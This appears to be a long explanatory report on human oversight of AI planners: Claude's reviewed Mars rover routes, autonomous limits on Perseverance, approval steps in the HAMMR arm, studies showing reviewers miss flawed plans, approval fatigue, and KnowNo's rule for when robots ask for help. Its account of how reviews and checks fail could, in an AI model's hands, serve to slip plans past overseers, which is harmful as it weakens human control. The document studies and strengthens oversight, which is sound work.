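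A mistake can also end a mission, because nobody can go to Mars and tow a rover out. In 2009 the rover Spirit got stuck in soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it.

Waiting for approval, by contrast, only delays the rover. A rover parked on firm ground is in a safe state, and it needs new instructions from Earth anyway. Claude also could not start a drive without approval, because it produced a file of commands on Earth that people had to transmit. On a household robot, the approval step would probably be software on the same computer as the planner, and a fault there could let an unapproved plan through.

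### What the engineers could see

Anthropic describes one of the changes the engineers made, on a part of the route that went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the engineers divided that part of the route more precisely.

Claude could not have found this problem by criticising its own route, because the information was missing from its images. Similarly, a simulation can only predict hazards that are in its map of the terrain. A HiRISE map that the team sent to the rover that month has one pixel for every 50 cm of ground, so many rocks and small ripples would be hard to make out.

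A reviewer therefore helps most when they have information or tools that the planner lacks. An engineer with only the orbital images would have been repeating Claude's work. The ground-level pictures helped the drivers just as opening the box would help the owner in the table-clearing example. But the reviewer has to use the information, and people sometimes approve plans with visible mistakes.

The two accounts of the drives don't quite agree. JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners and created the route without their input. But according to Anthropic, Claude lacked some of the planners' pictures, at least those of the ripples, and the second claim is true only of the route before the drivers changed it. Neither account lists all the changes or estimates what would have happened without them. Because the rover never drove Claude's unedited route, the two successful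 drives show that the model and its reviewers can produce a safe route together, but not how often the model would do so alone.

If Claude were given the ground-level pictures, it might avoid the ripples itself, but the engineers would no longer have information that it lacks, and they would need another way to check its work.

A language model can also help with the review instead of the planning. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers questions about routes for a simulated moon rover. A conventional planner chooses the routes, and the assistant can't overrule it, but it can rerun the planner with a different start time or an extra stop. It can also simulate a route many times at varying speeds and report how often the rover finishes within its 24 hours.

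In tests with a prepared set of questions, 90.9% of the assistant's answers were faithful to the planner's output. At that rate, a reviewer who asked ten questions would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one unfaithful answer, if the errors are independent. The assistant should therefore show the planner's own figures next to its explanation. Ho and colleagues measured the quality of the answers, which does not show whether such answers lead people to approve better routes.

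### Half the planning time

The project's engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time it takes to plan a route. Anthropic, which sells the model, reported this forecast but doesn't say how many hours planning takes with or without Claude. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the time spent on review. If checking a model's route takes longer than checking a colleague's, the real saving will be smaller.

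The rover team has lost staff, so it has good reason to want the extra time. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that 25 people left the team that controls the rover's driving, arm and sampling between September 2024 and December 2025. Because of budget cuts, the team replaced only 40% of them.

Anthropic also counts spending less time on training as a benefit, but that could weaken the review in the long run. The drivers who changed Claude's route knew what sand ripples can do to a rover, and people who rarely plan routes themselves may learn this less well.

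### Steering without permission

Perseverance makes many decisions that nobody on Earth has approved in advance. Its driving software, AutoNav, builds 3D maps of the surroundings, marks hazards and plans a path between waypoints that people have chosen, according to Popular Science's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record*. It does this while the rover is moving, whereas older rovers had to stop to do it. ScienceAlert reports that Perseverance once drove 700 m without human review.

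The rover's driving modes give it different amounts of freedom. The table shows how far it had driven in each by 11 December 2025, according to Maimone and colleagues.

| Mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around obstacles it detects and zones that human planners have closed | 75% |
| Guarded | Follows the path from Earth but stops at an obstacle | 0.6% |
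| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth and ignores its own terrain analysis | 23% |

Maimone and colleagues also write that the rover did over 90% of its driving autonomously, and news reports often repeat this figure. The higher number may include stretches where the rover analysed the terrain but didn't use the result to steer. By either count, the rover chose its own path for most of the distance. On the day it drove farthest, in June 2025, it chose its own path for 403 of 412 m.

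This freedom is acceptable because engineers set limits beforehand, such as on tilt and wheel slip, and the rover stops itself when it reaches one, without waiting for a signal from Earth. The rover measures slip by comparing successive camera images to see how far it has moved.

The slip limit has caught errors that human planners missed. In autumn 2024 the team chose an uphill route that looked easy, with a moderate slope and seemingly harmless ground. The soil gave the wheels very little grip, and many drives ended early. The planners eventually found a way up where rocks showed through the soil. AutoNav could not have warned them, because it checks the shape of the ground rather than its grip. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) treats wheel slip as a separate problem that a geometrically safe path doesn't solve.

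Limits that are too strict also cause problems. At first, AutoNav could climb slopes of at most 16 degrees, a figure based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. In spring 2024 the ground was so steep or rocky that AutoNav couldn't be used for two months. According to *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026), the engineers ran thousands of simulations before relaxing the limits to 24 degrees of tilt and 20 cm of clearance under the rover's belly.

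People can also relax a limit for a single drive. Late in 2024 the rover crossed ground so featureless that its software couldn't measure its movement, and two drives halted. For the next drive, the planners switched off the protection that had halted them and required one successful measurement every 20 m. They knew the rover could free itself even if its wheels turned for 20 m without moving it forward, and the ground there was firm. A robot shouldn't be able to make this exception for itself, because the limit exists to catch its mistakes.

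### Scheduling without permission

The rover also schedules its own activities. Engineers used to fix the time of each activity in advance and leave generous margins, which wasted time and energy when a job finished early. Since October 2023, software called the Onboard Planner has decided when to run the activities that people choose, when to heat the motors and instruments, and when the rover should sleep. People can mark some activities as optional, and the rover does them only if it has enough energy and time.

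*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by late September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans over 656 Martian days and revised its schedule 10,688 times, or about 16 times a day. If each revision had needed approval from Earth, with a 40-minute round trip for signals, the rover would have spent nearly 11 hours a day waiting.

The rover's science productivity has risen by more than 10%, according to *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (Aerospace America, 2026). An earlier, informal analysis by Chien found that the rover completed 96% of its optional activities over more than 300 days, which added about 7.7% to the planned work. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the gain is growing. People who worked on the software also report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and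 Gaines, 2026) that idle time fell significantly.

A poor schedule usually does less harm than a bad route, because the rover can often repeat a missed observation the next day. But the planner also controls heating and battery use, so a serious fault could damage the rover. Engineers tested the planner for two years before relying on it, including three short trials on Mars. They also proved that each scheduling run always ends. In almost two years of use, the team never had to go back to fixed schedules because of a fault.

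AutoNav and the Onboard Planner are not language models, so engineers can analyse their rules and test them against known limits. A language model may make a mistake that nobody thought to test for, which is a good reason to keep checking each of Claude's routes even though the rover steers and schedules without human approval.

### After the two drives

As of the end of October 2026, NASA does not appear to have announced another drive planned by a language model. That month, Verma said the team was still exploring the use of generative AI to guide AutoNav. By then the rover had driven 45.22 km, farther than any other vehicle on another world. Claude's two routes account for about 1% of that distance.

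In February 2026 the rover used pictures from its own cameras to find its position on an orbital map. It repeats the calculation and accepts the answer only if two results agree to within about 10 cm. This method should eventually allow a single approved plan to cover a much longer drive, of a kilometre or more.

Longer drives would also make human review less useful. The engineers caught the sand ripples because they had ground-level pictures, but the rover's cameras can't show them a whole kilometre in that detail. For most of a route that long, they would have only the same orbital images as the model, and the rover's safety would depend more on its own limits.

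## Approving every plan on a robot arm, and what reviewers miss

The engineers who approved the two Mars drives had a simulator and pictures that the model lacked. Someone working with a robot arm may have to approve plans all day with little information beyond the plan itself. *HAMMR* (Shanmugasundaram and Mäkitalo, 2026) describes a system, built at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, that cannot move a simulated arm until a person accepts its plan.

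### What the person approves

HAMMR consists of four software agents and uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as its language model. The first agent, the planner, identifies the kind of task from the wording of a command such as "pick up the red cube". Each kind has a preset sequence of movements. To pick something up, the arm opens its gripper, approaches the object, grasps it, keeps the gripper closed and moves to the target.

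The planner fills in this sequence and gives a reason for each step. For example, the gripper first goes to a point 15 cm above the object so that it can descend without hitting anything. The planner also adds a risk label and values that the person can adjust, such as the approach height. If the person types "increase grasp offset to 0.02m", the software checks the new value and updates the plan.

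The planner can't use the tools that move the arm while it is planning. This is safer than telling a model to wait, because a model can ignore or misread an instruction. But Shanmugasundaram and Mäkitalo don't say whether the person approves the plan by pressing a button or by typing a reply that the model interprets. A button would be safer, since a model might treat "fine, but go slower" as approval.

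After the person approves the plan, the other three agents work in a fixed order. The first takes a camera picture, the second finds the objects in it, and the third moves the arm and halts if a step fails. The person could therefore approve "put the box on the shelf" before the software has identified which object is the box. HAMMR could take the picture before asking for approval, since this doesn't move the arm, and show the person the chosen object with an outline around it.

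### Eight failures after approval

The arm succeeded in 67 of 75 trials (89%), with 15 trials for each of five tasks. It succeeded every time at two of the tasks, reaching a target and pressing a button. It failed three times at lifting an object because the gripper was badly aligned, three times at putting rubbish in a bin because of errors in locating objects, and twice at stacking blocks because they were unstable when it put them down.

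All eight failures happened while the arm was carrying out a sound plan, so no reviewer could have prevented them by reading the plan. Approving every plan without reading it would have produced the same 67 successes, so the 89% success rate measures how well the arm works, not the value of approval.

The absence of planning errors is also weak evidence that the planner is reliable, because the arm repeatedly carried out much the same five plans, one ready-made sequence for each of five tasks. A model could make far more mistakes in planning for a request such as "clear the table". An approval step is meant to let people catch bad plans, but Shanmugasundaram and Mäkitalo did not test whether people notice them.

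### A risk label that counts objects

HAMMR's risk label depends on how many objects the arm has to handle. A task without grasping is low risk, a task with one object is medium risk, and a task with several objects that the software has to track is high risk. The table applies this rule to some invented tasks.

| Task | Label under HAMMR's rule | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button that starts a metal press | Low | The press crushes someone's hand |
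| Push a pan of hot oil aside | Low | The oil burns someone |
| Put a full box of tablets in the bin | Medium | The owner loses her medicine |
| Put an empty yoghurt pot in the bin | Medium | Nothing much |
| Stack three sponges | High | The sponges fall over |

The label is a fair guide to how difficult a task is for the arm, but an easy task can still be dangerous. A wrong label may also be worse than no label, because a reviewer who sees "low" will probably read the plan less carefully.

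A better label would depend on what happens if the step goes wrong, whether anyone can undo it, and who is nearby. A language model could estimate this, but it might again mistake the medicine box for rubbish and call the step harmless. Engineers could instead list actions that always count as high risk, such as throwing things away, handling heat or blades, and pressing buttons on other machines.

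The label would matter more in the factory that Shanmugasundaram and Mäkitalo have in mind for HAMMR, where one supervisor would command several robots. Approval is mandatory in the prototype, but in the factory routine low-risk actions would run without it, and the supervisor would review only plans that were new or critical to safety. They don't say whether the present label would decide which plans reach the supervisor. If it did, an arm could start the metal press without a person's approval.

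### What pilots missed

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether people notice what they are consenting to. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions, and they could refuse or change what the aircraft's automation proposed. Each descent contained a different conflict for them to find.

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes two main kinds of conflict: goal conflicts and implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, for example an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction makes sense, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries out the instruction in an unwanted way.

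The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation proceed. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of such an extra. When a pilot changes the landing runway in a 757's flight computer, the computer deletes the altitude limits already entered for the descent. This is sensible if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but wrong if it is only moving to a parallel runway. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they check for what they expect and have no reason to check for this.

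Someone reading a robot's plan could easily make the same mistake. An owner who asked the robot to clear the table might check the plan for the plates and the napkin, find both and approve it. She could miss a line about her medicine because she wasn't expecting one.

Reviewers can also miss an error after opening the right screen. According to Olson, in one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that would have revealed an error still missed it. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A robot's log might likewise show that its owner opened and accepted a plan, but that wouldn't prove she understood it.

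The pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were the least likely to notice when an automated system for handling instructions behaved wrongly. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation that appears to cover the same experiment, found that high trust in air traffic control made detection worse. Low trust in the automation also made it worse, so warning people not to trust a robot may not make them better reviewers.

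The pilots had to fly while they checked, which made their job harder than just reading a list. But they also met a conflict in every descent, which gave them more reason to stay alert than a reviewer who sees a bad plan once a week.

Having the machine wait for consent still seems to work better than letting it act unless someone objects. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people worked with software agents that made mistakes about one time in ten when finding and classifying targets. People left the agents' wrong labels uncorrected most often when they had only a veto. They also chose the wrong route twice with a veto and once with consent, although such small numbers could easily be chance.

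### Plans that looked fine

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judged plans written by a language model. The plans were for a software agent, not a robot. The agent ran six errands in a simulation, using GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now long out of date. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws.

The 248 participants were in four groups. One could only read the plans and watch the results, one could edit the plans, one could correct each action during execution, and one could do both. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the answers from the two groups that could not edit the plans. The last column shows how often the errand succeeded when nobody could intervene.

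| Errand | Plan | Trusted the plan | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, these readers trusted about 87% of both the flawed and the correct plans. The errands differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't exact, but reading the plans barely helped people tell good ones from bad.

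Trusting the flawed credit-card plan was somewhat reasonable, because it still worked 78% of the time. The currency plan is a clearer failure, because it never worked and most people trusted it anyway. It put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so the agent skipped one of them. The participants' tutorial had covered this rule, but the plan mentioned both transactions and seemed fine when read. Like the pilots, the participants missed a difference between the wording and what the machine would do.

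The plan for the trip was correct, but the agent usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reading the plan more carefully would not have prevented this. When people could check each action as it came up, success rose from about 5% to 22%. This suggests that some choices are easier to judge once they are concrete, though most participants still let the wrong itinerary through.

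Editing the plans had mixed results. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Success on the currency errand rose from zero to between 10% and 13%, because a few people split the faulty step in two. But people also damaged correct plans, and the success rate for the alarm fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Taking part in both planning and execution was more demanding, and people who edited plans felt less confident in them.

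One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The money was imaginary and the bonus for each good plan was five pence, so people might read more carefully if the plans involved their own medicine. However, half of the plans they saw were flawed, far more than a useful robot would produce. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be just as hard to spot.

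HAMMR gives a reason for every step, but the evidence that this kind of help makes mistakes easier to find is not encouraging. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid recommended one of two manoeuvres. People followed its advice 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong, so they caught some errors. But people who had extra information about the aid followed its wrong advice more often than the others did (60.6% compared with 51.3%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

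A reason helps most when it states an assumption that the reader can check. An owner who knows the box is full would spot the mistake in "Box to the bin, because the box is empty." "Box to the bin, to leave the table tidy" would explain the plan just as accurately, but she couldn't tell from it that the robot had assumed the box was empty.

### Changing a plan in conversation

A reviewer who finds a mistake needs a way to correct it. HAMMR accepts typed changes, and the arm in Bangkok could reorder its steps when asked. *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) tested such changes with ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot.

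Their system watches a video of a person doing a task and turns it into a plan for a robot arm. It converts the numbers for an object's position into phrases such as "plate center, touching, turning 90°". The user reads the plan on a screen and asks for changes by voice, and GPT-4o rewrites it. The arm moves only after the user sends the final version.

The participants started with a plan for wiping the top part of a tray and had to extend it to the whole tray. All ten produced a working plan, using 2.4 requests on average and 24 in total. They rated four of the model's changes as only partly satisfactory and three as unsatisfactory. After each of those three, they restored the previous version and tried again. This feature is useful because users don't have to get the model to correct its mistake through further requests.

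In some of the partly satisfactory cases, the model had made changes that nobody requested. Pilots were worst at noticing these additions. A user who asks for one change will probably check it and may overlook another further down.

Ordinary phrasing also caused errors. Merlo and colleagues gave the model 20 requests to pour more or less water from a jug, and it handled 17 correctly. When asked to "leave a little less space in the glass", which means pouring more, the model tilted the jug less, which would have poured less. Someone reading the new plan can catch this error only if they understand how the tilt angle affects the amount poured. A drawing of the glass with the expected water level would be easier to check.

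The participants knew from the start that the plan was incomplete, and the researchers did not hide any errors for them to find. The experiment shows that people without programming experience can improve a robot's plan by talking to it, but it didn't test how many bad plans they would accept if they had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Two hundred plans a day

An invented workshop has a robot that produces 200 plans a day. A person spends 20 seconds on each, 1% of the plans are bad, and the person catches half of the bad ones. The review time is

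$$200 \times 20\ \text{s} = 4{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 67\ \text{minutes}$$

and the number of bad plans that get through is

$$200 \times 0.01 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1\ \text{per day}.$$

The workshop spends more than an hour a day reviewing plans to prevent one bad plan, and the robot still carries out another. Whether the review is worth the time depends on how much damage a bad plan could do. An hour is a lot to spend keeping a screwdriver out of the wrong drawer, but it is well spent if it keeps someone's hand out of a press.

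The 67 minutes also don't include the interruptions. In an eight-hour day, a new request arrives every 2.4 minutes on average, so the reviewer can hardly do other work that needs concentration. Nearly all the plans are fine, and a reviewer who has accepted 99 good plans in a row has learned that pressing "accept" works and will be tempted to press it sooner next time. This approval fatigue makes consent perfunctory, as Billings feared would happen in the cockpit.

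The catch rate of one half may also be too high. Readers in the errand experiment distrusted about 13% of plans, whether or not the plans were flawed. A reviewer who did no better would, on average, let through about 1.7 of the two bad plans each day and reject about 26 good ones.

The table compares some other arrangements. All the catch rates are invented.

| Arrangement | Review time per day | Bad plans carried out per day |
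|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 2 |
| All 200 plans, 20 seconds each, half of the bad ones caught | 67 minutes | 1 |
| All 200 plans, 5 seconds each, a tenth caught | 17 minutes | 1.8 |
| 20 selected plans, including 90% of the bad ones, 60 seconds each, 80% caught | 20 minutes | 0.56 |
| 20 selected plans, including 50% of the bad ones, 60 seconds each, 80% caught | 20 minutes | 1.2 |

Reviewing fewer plans can therefore be safer as well as quicker, but only if the selection includes enough of the bad ones. With these numbers, it has to include at least 62.5% of them to match a review of all 200. A selection based on HAMMR's label would send the sponges to the reviewer and let the metal press start without review.

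### Making a review more useful

He and colleagues suggest letting the agent run its whole plan in a simulation first, so a person can see the result and decide whether to intervene. In the currency errand, the simulated account would have shown one transaction instead of two, which is much easier to notice than a badly divided step. Merlo and colleagues are also considering a simulator for checking plans. But, as with the rover's map, a simulation can't show what the software has missed, such as the tablets inside the box.

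He and colleagues also propose showing the predicted action next to each step of the plan. A reviewer would then see that the step "buy euros and sell dollars" led to a single purchase. On a robot, the equivalent would be to show the skill call and a picture of the object it refers to.

The presentation of the plan matters too. Olson recommends using colour, brightness or sound to draw attention to important information, and pictures instead of numbers where a pilot would otherwise have to combine several values. A robot's screen could highlight irreversible steps, steps the person didn't ask for, and changes since the last version. It should leave the rest plain, because too many warnings make a screen hard to read.

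Pressing "accept" takes almost no thought. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended that when a machine suggests a single action, the person should carry it out by hand or by voice, because this would encourage operators to review the recommendation. The owner of the table-clearing robot could be required to name each thing she is willing to throw away. She would say "napkin" but probably not "tablets". Naming everything would be unbearable for 200 plans a day, so it makes sense only for the few steps that can do lasting harm.

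Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because two people looking at the same list tend to miss the same line. Olson cites research in which a second crew member caught relatively few errors because both pilots had much the same picture of the situation. If each reviewer missed half of the bad plans, only a quarter would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, but more would if they tended to miss the same ones. The second reviewer should therefore have different information, such as a view from another camera.

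The workshop also needs to know its real catch rate. At two bad plans a day, collecting a hundred would take 50 days, and nobody would know about the ones that caused no visible damage. The workshop could instead mix deliberately bad plans into the queue and count how many the reviewer rejects. The software would have to block these plans from the arm even if the reviewer approved them, and the reviewer should know that such tests happen.

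### When an approved plan needs fresh approval

Circumstances may change between a person approving a plan and the robot carrying it out. Suppose a nurse approves a hospital robot's plan to collect a package of medicine from the pharmacy, take it to room 12, check the patient's wristband and hand the package over. While the robot is on its way, the hospital's records show that the patient has moved to room 15, and the language model rewrites the plan.

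The nurse agreed to give a particular package to a particular patient and did not care which corridor the robot used. If a corridor is blocked, the robot can take another without asking, much as Perseverance steers between waypoints that people have approved. If the room changes, the robot should ask again, because the medicine may reach somebody else if the record is wrong.

| What changes on the way | Fresh approval? | Reason |
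|---|---|---|
| A corridor is blocked and the robot takes another | No | The package and the patient are the same |
| The records give a new room | Yes | Someone else could receive the medicine |
| The nurse names a new room herself | Yes, a quick confirmation | The robot may have misheard her |
| The new plan leaves out the wristband check | Yes | The nurse relied on that check |
| The robot starts three hours late | Yes | The patient's treatment may have changed |

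A language model should not decide whether its own change is important, because it may have misjudged the change as well. Ordinary software can store the approved plan and check every skill call against it before the robot acts. If the nurse approved `deliver(package_17, room_12)` and the next call is `deliver(package_17, room_15)`, the software holds the call until she answers.

The new request should show every difference between the two plans, including anything removed. The 757's deleted altitude limits show why. If the model writes a new plan for room 15 and omits the wristband check, a nurse who sees only the new list has to notice that the check is missing. If the old step is still shown but crossed out, she is very unlikely to miss the change.

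A 1995 plane crash shows what can happen when a machine accepts a new destination without checking it. According to Olson, a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, had permission to fly directly to a point called Rozo. The crew entered "R", which the flight computer interpreted as a radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles in the opposite direction. The computer turned the aircraft almost all the way round while it was descending among mountains. The crew, short of time, took nearly a minute to realise they were going the wrong way, and the aircraft crashed. A simple check on whether the new point lay near the planned route could have triggered a request for the crew to confirm it.

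While it waits for an answer, the hospital robot should keep hold of the package and stay clear of doors and beds. The original plan that the nurse approves can also include what to do if nobody replies, such as taking the medicine back to the pharmacy after ten minutes. She could also agree in advance that the robot may follow the patient to any room on the same ward, so it wouldn't have to ask again each time the patient is moved.

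HAMMR avoids most of these questions because its arm follows a fixed sequence and halts when a step fails. Shanmugasundaram and Mäkitalo don't describe what happens next, such as whether a second attempt needs a second approval. In the errand experiment, people could not return to the plan once execution had started, so anyone who noticed the missing currency transaction then could not add a step for it. A person who approves a robot's plan should be able to reopen it while the robot is still working on it.

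## Robots that ask for help only when unsure

A workshop that reviews only some of its robot's plans needs a good way to decide which ones to review. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method developed at Princeton University and Google DeepMind that selects them using the language model's own probabilities. The robot carries out the next step if only one looks plausible, and asks a person to choose if several do.

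With KnowNo, approval is optional, and a statistical rule determines when the robot asks for it. The robot asks before it moves, whereas the cleaning robots called an operator only after an action had failed.

### Turning the next step into a multiple-choice question

A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, but the probability of a whole sentence is a poor measure of confidence because longer sentences usually score lower. For example, "put the box on the shelf" and "put the small cardboard box on the upper shelf" can describe the same step but get very different scores.

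KnowNo avoids this by making the model write four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list and labels it A to E. The model then has to pick the correct option by letter, and its probabilities for the five letters become the scores. In tasks with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help 79% of the time with this method and every time when Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead.

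These scores can still be misleading, since a model may give 90% to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Conformal prediction, the statistical method behind KnowNo, corrects for this by using past cases in which someone has marked the right answer. Let $\hat f(x)_y$ be the probability the model gives to option $y$ in situation $x$. Each of the $N$ past cases gets a score that is high if the model gave the correct option $y_i$ a low probability:

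$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

The user chooses an error allowance $\epsilon$, such as 20%. The cut-off $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation, the options that pass form the prediction set:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

If the new situation comes from the same source as the past cases, the correct option $y$ is in this set with at least the chosen probability:

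$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

The robot acts alone only if the set contains exactly one option, so it also asks if no option passes.

### Nineteen past cases and a box

Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot has marked the right answer in 19 past situations and allows an error rate of 20%. Then $k = 20 \times 0.8 = 16$, so the cut-off is the 16th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, an option needs a probability of at least $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$ to pass. The robot now reaches the medicine box, with four options instead of five to keep the example short.

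| Next step | Probability | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Put the box on the shelf | 0.48 | Yes |
| Put the box in the bin | 0.35 | Yes |
| Leave the box on the table | 0.12 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

Two options pass, so the robot asks whether the box of medicine belongs on the shelf or in the bin. If the model had given the bin a score of 0.80, only the bin would have passed, and the robot would have thrown the box away without asking.

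The 80% guarantee comes from ranking the new score with the 19 old ones. If all 20 come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It is therefore among the lowest 16 with probability 16/20, or 80%, and in those cases the correct option passes.

The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A worse model gets a more lenient cut-off, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. In the kitchen tests described below, GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E regardless of their content. It still met the success target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the main model, Google's PaLM 2.

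The 80% is also an average over all the sets of past cases the owner might have collected. With only 19 cases, about one set in a hundred would give a real figure below about 56%. With 400 cases, that threshold rises to about 75%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the error allowance so that the target held with 99% probability. Marking the answers took them between one and a half and four hours.

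If each step of a ten-step job is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole job is right only about 60% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on complete jobs rather than single steps. It scores each past job by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step, and it applies the resulting cut-off to every step of a new job. The guarantee then covers the whole job.

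### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots in two main settings. In one, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, which the model had been told only in part. In the other, a wheeled robot put away or threw out items in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a threshold. They adjusted the threshold so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

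| Setting and target | Method | Right plan | Job completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help made a large difference, especially in sorting, where it nearly doubled the share of completed jobs. KnowNo matched the simpler rule's plan success while asking for help 14 percentage points less often. In simulation, it reduced the help needed by up to 24% at some success levels.

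The robots still asked for help often. In 92% of the sorting trials, the arm needed help at least once, and an owner who had to answer a question in nearly every job might prefer to sort the food herself. The researchers had made many of the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot in an ordinary home might ask fewer questions. When the only difficulty was an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, the simulated robot asked 18% of the time. Current models are much better than PaLM 2 and would probably resolve more of these names by themselves, but they still couldn't tell which of two drawers the owner meant without asking.

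A simpler alternative is to have the model state whether it is certain. This worked well at some success levels, but the user could not choose the level.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only whether the robot chooses the right step, not whether it carries out the step successfully. The kitchen robot chose the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, because its skills worked about 86% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the description of the scene is correct, so the robot may not ask for help when its vision software makes an error.

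The guarantee also fails in unfamiliar settings. Cases from an office kitchen are a poor guide to a home with medicine and toddlers, because the model's scores may behave differently there. The method includes no warning to the owner that the guarantee has stopped applying. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its cases in the home where it will work. At ten questions a day, collecting 400 cases would take 40 days, and the household might have changed by then.

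The correct step may also be missing from the model's list. For example, the owner might want the box in the bathroom cabinet. The right answer is then "an option not listed here", and if it passes, she can name the cabinet. But if the model gives the shelf 0.75, only the shelf passes, and the robot puts the box there without asking.

Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. If the kitchen robot's helper gave one wrong answer in twenty, success would fall by about three percentage points ($0.67 \times 0.05$). A wrong answer can matter far more on a road. In January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the worker answered "No". Waymo says its cars can reject a remote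 worker's advice, but this one followed it and drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

Lucky guesses also count as successes under the guarantee. In one kitchen task, a person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer without saying which of the two drawers they meant. Only the top drawer passed the confidence threshold, so the robot used it without asking. The person had meant the top drawer, but Ren and colleagues attribute the robot's choice to the model's bias towards top drawers.

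For a household, the most serious gap is that the guarantee applies to the average error rate over all tasks, so the errors can be concentrated in one kind of task. If one job in fifty involves medicine and the robot confidently gets every one of those wrong, the errors amount to only 2% of all tasks, and a guarantee of at most 15% errors can still hold.

A separate cut-off for throwing things away, with an error allowance of perhaps 1%, would help. That allowance requires at least 99 marked cases of throwing things away, because with fewer, the formula gives a $k$ larger than the number of scores. Until the owner has collected those cases, the robot would have to ask every time.

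### Later versions

More recent work tries to reduce how often the robot asks for help, or to apply the same statistics elsewhere in the robot. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planning model further so that fewer options pass the cut-off. It reports smaller prediction sets and fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. Fewer requests should also reduce approval fatigue. The ranking argument still holds after this training if developers calibrate the new model on cases it hasn't been trained on.

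*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that checks a robot's movements. The robot generates several candidate actions, predicts the result of each and describes it in words, and the model judges which ones suit the task. This check is closer to what the arm will do, which KnowNo does not consider. However, the model can judge only the predicted results, and a prediction may not account for details such as a bottle being slippery.

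*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses the method when translating instructions into temporal logic, a formal language that can state the order of events, such as checking a patient's wristband before handing over medicine. *ENCP* (2026) applies it to robots that navigate using written directions and camera images.

### How many robots one person can supervise

A question takes up a person's time, and that time limits how many robots one person can look after. Researchers estimate the limit with a quantity called fan-out:

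$$\text{robots per person} = 1 + \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

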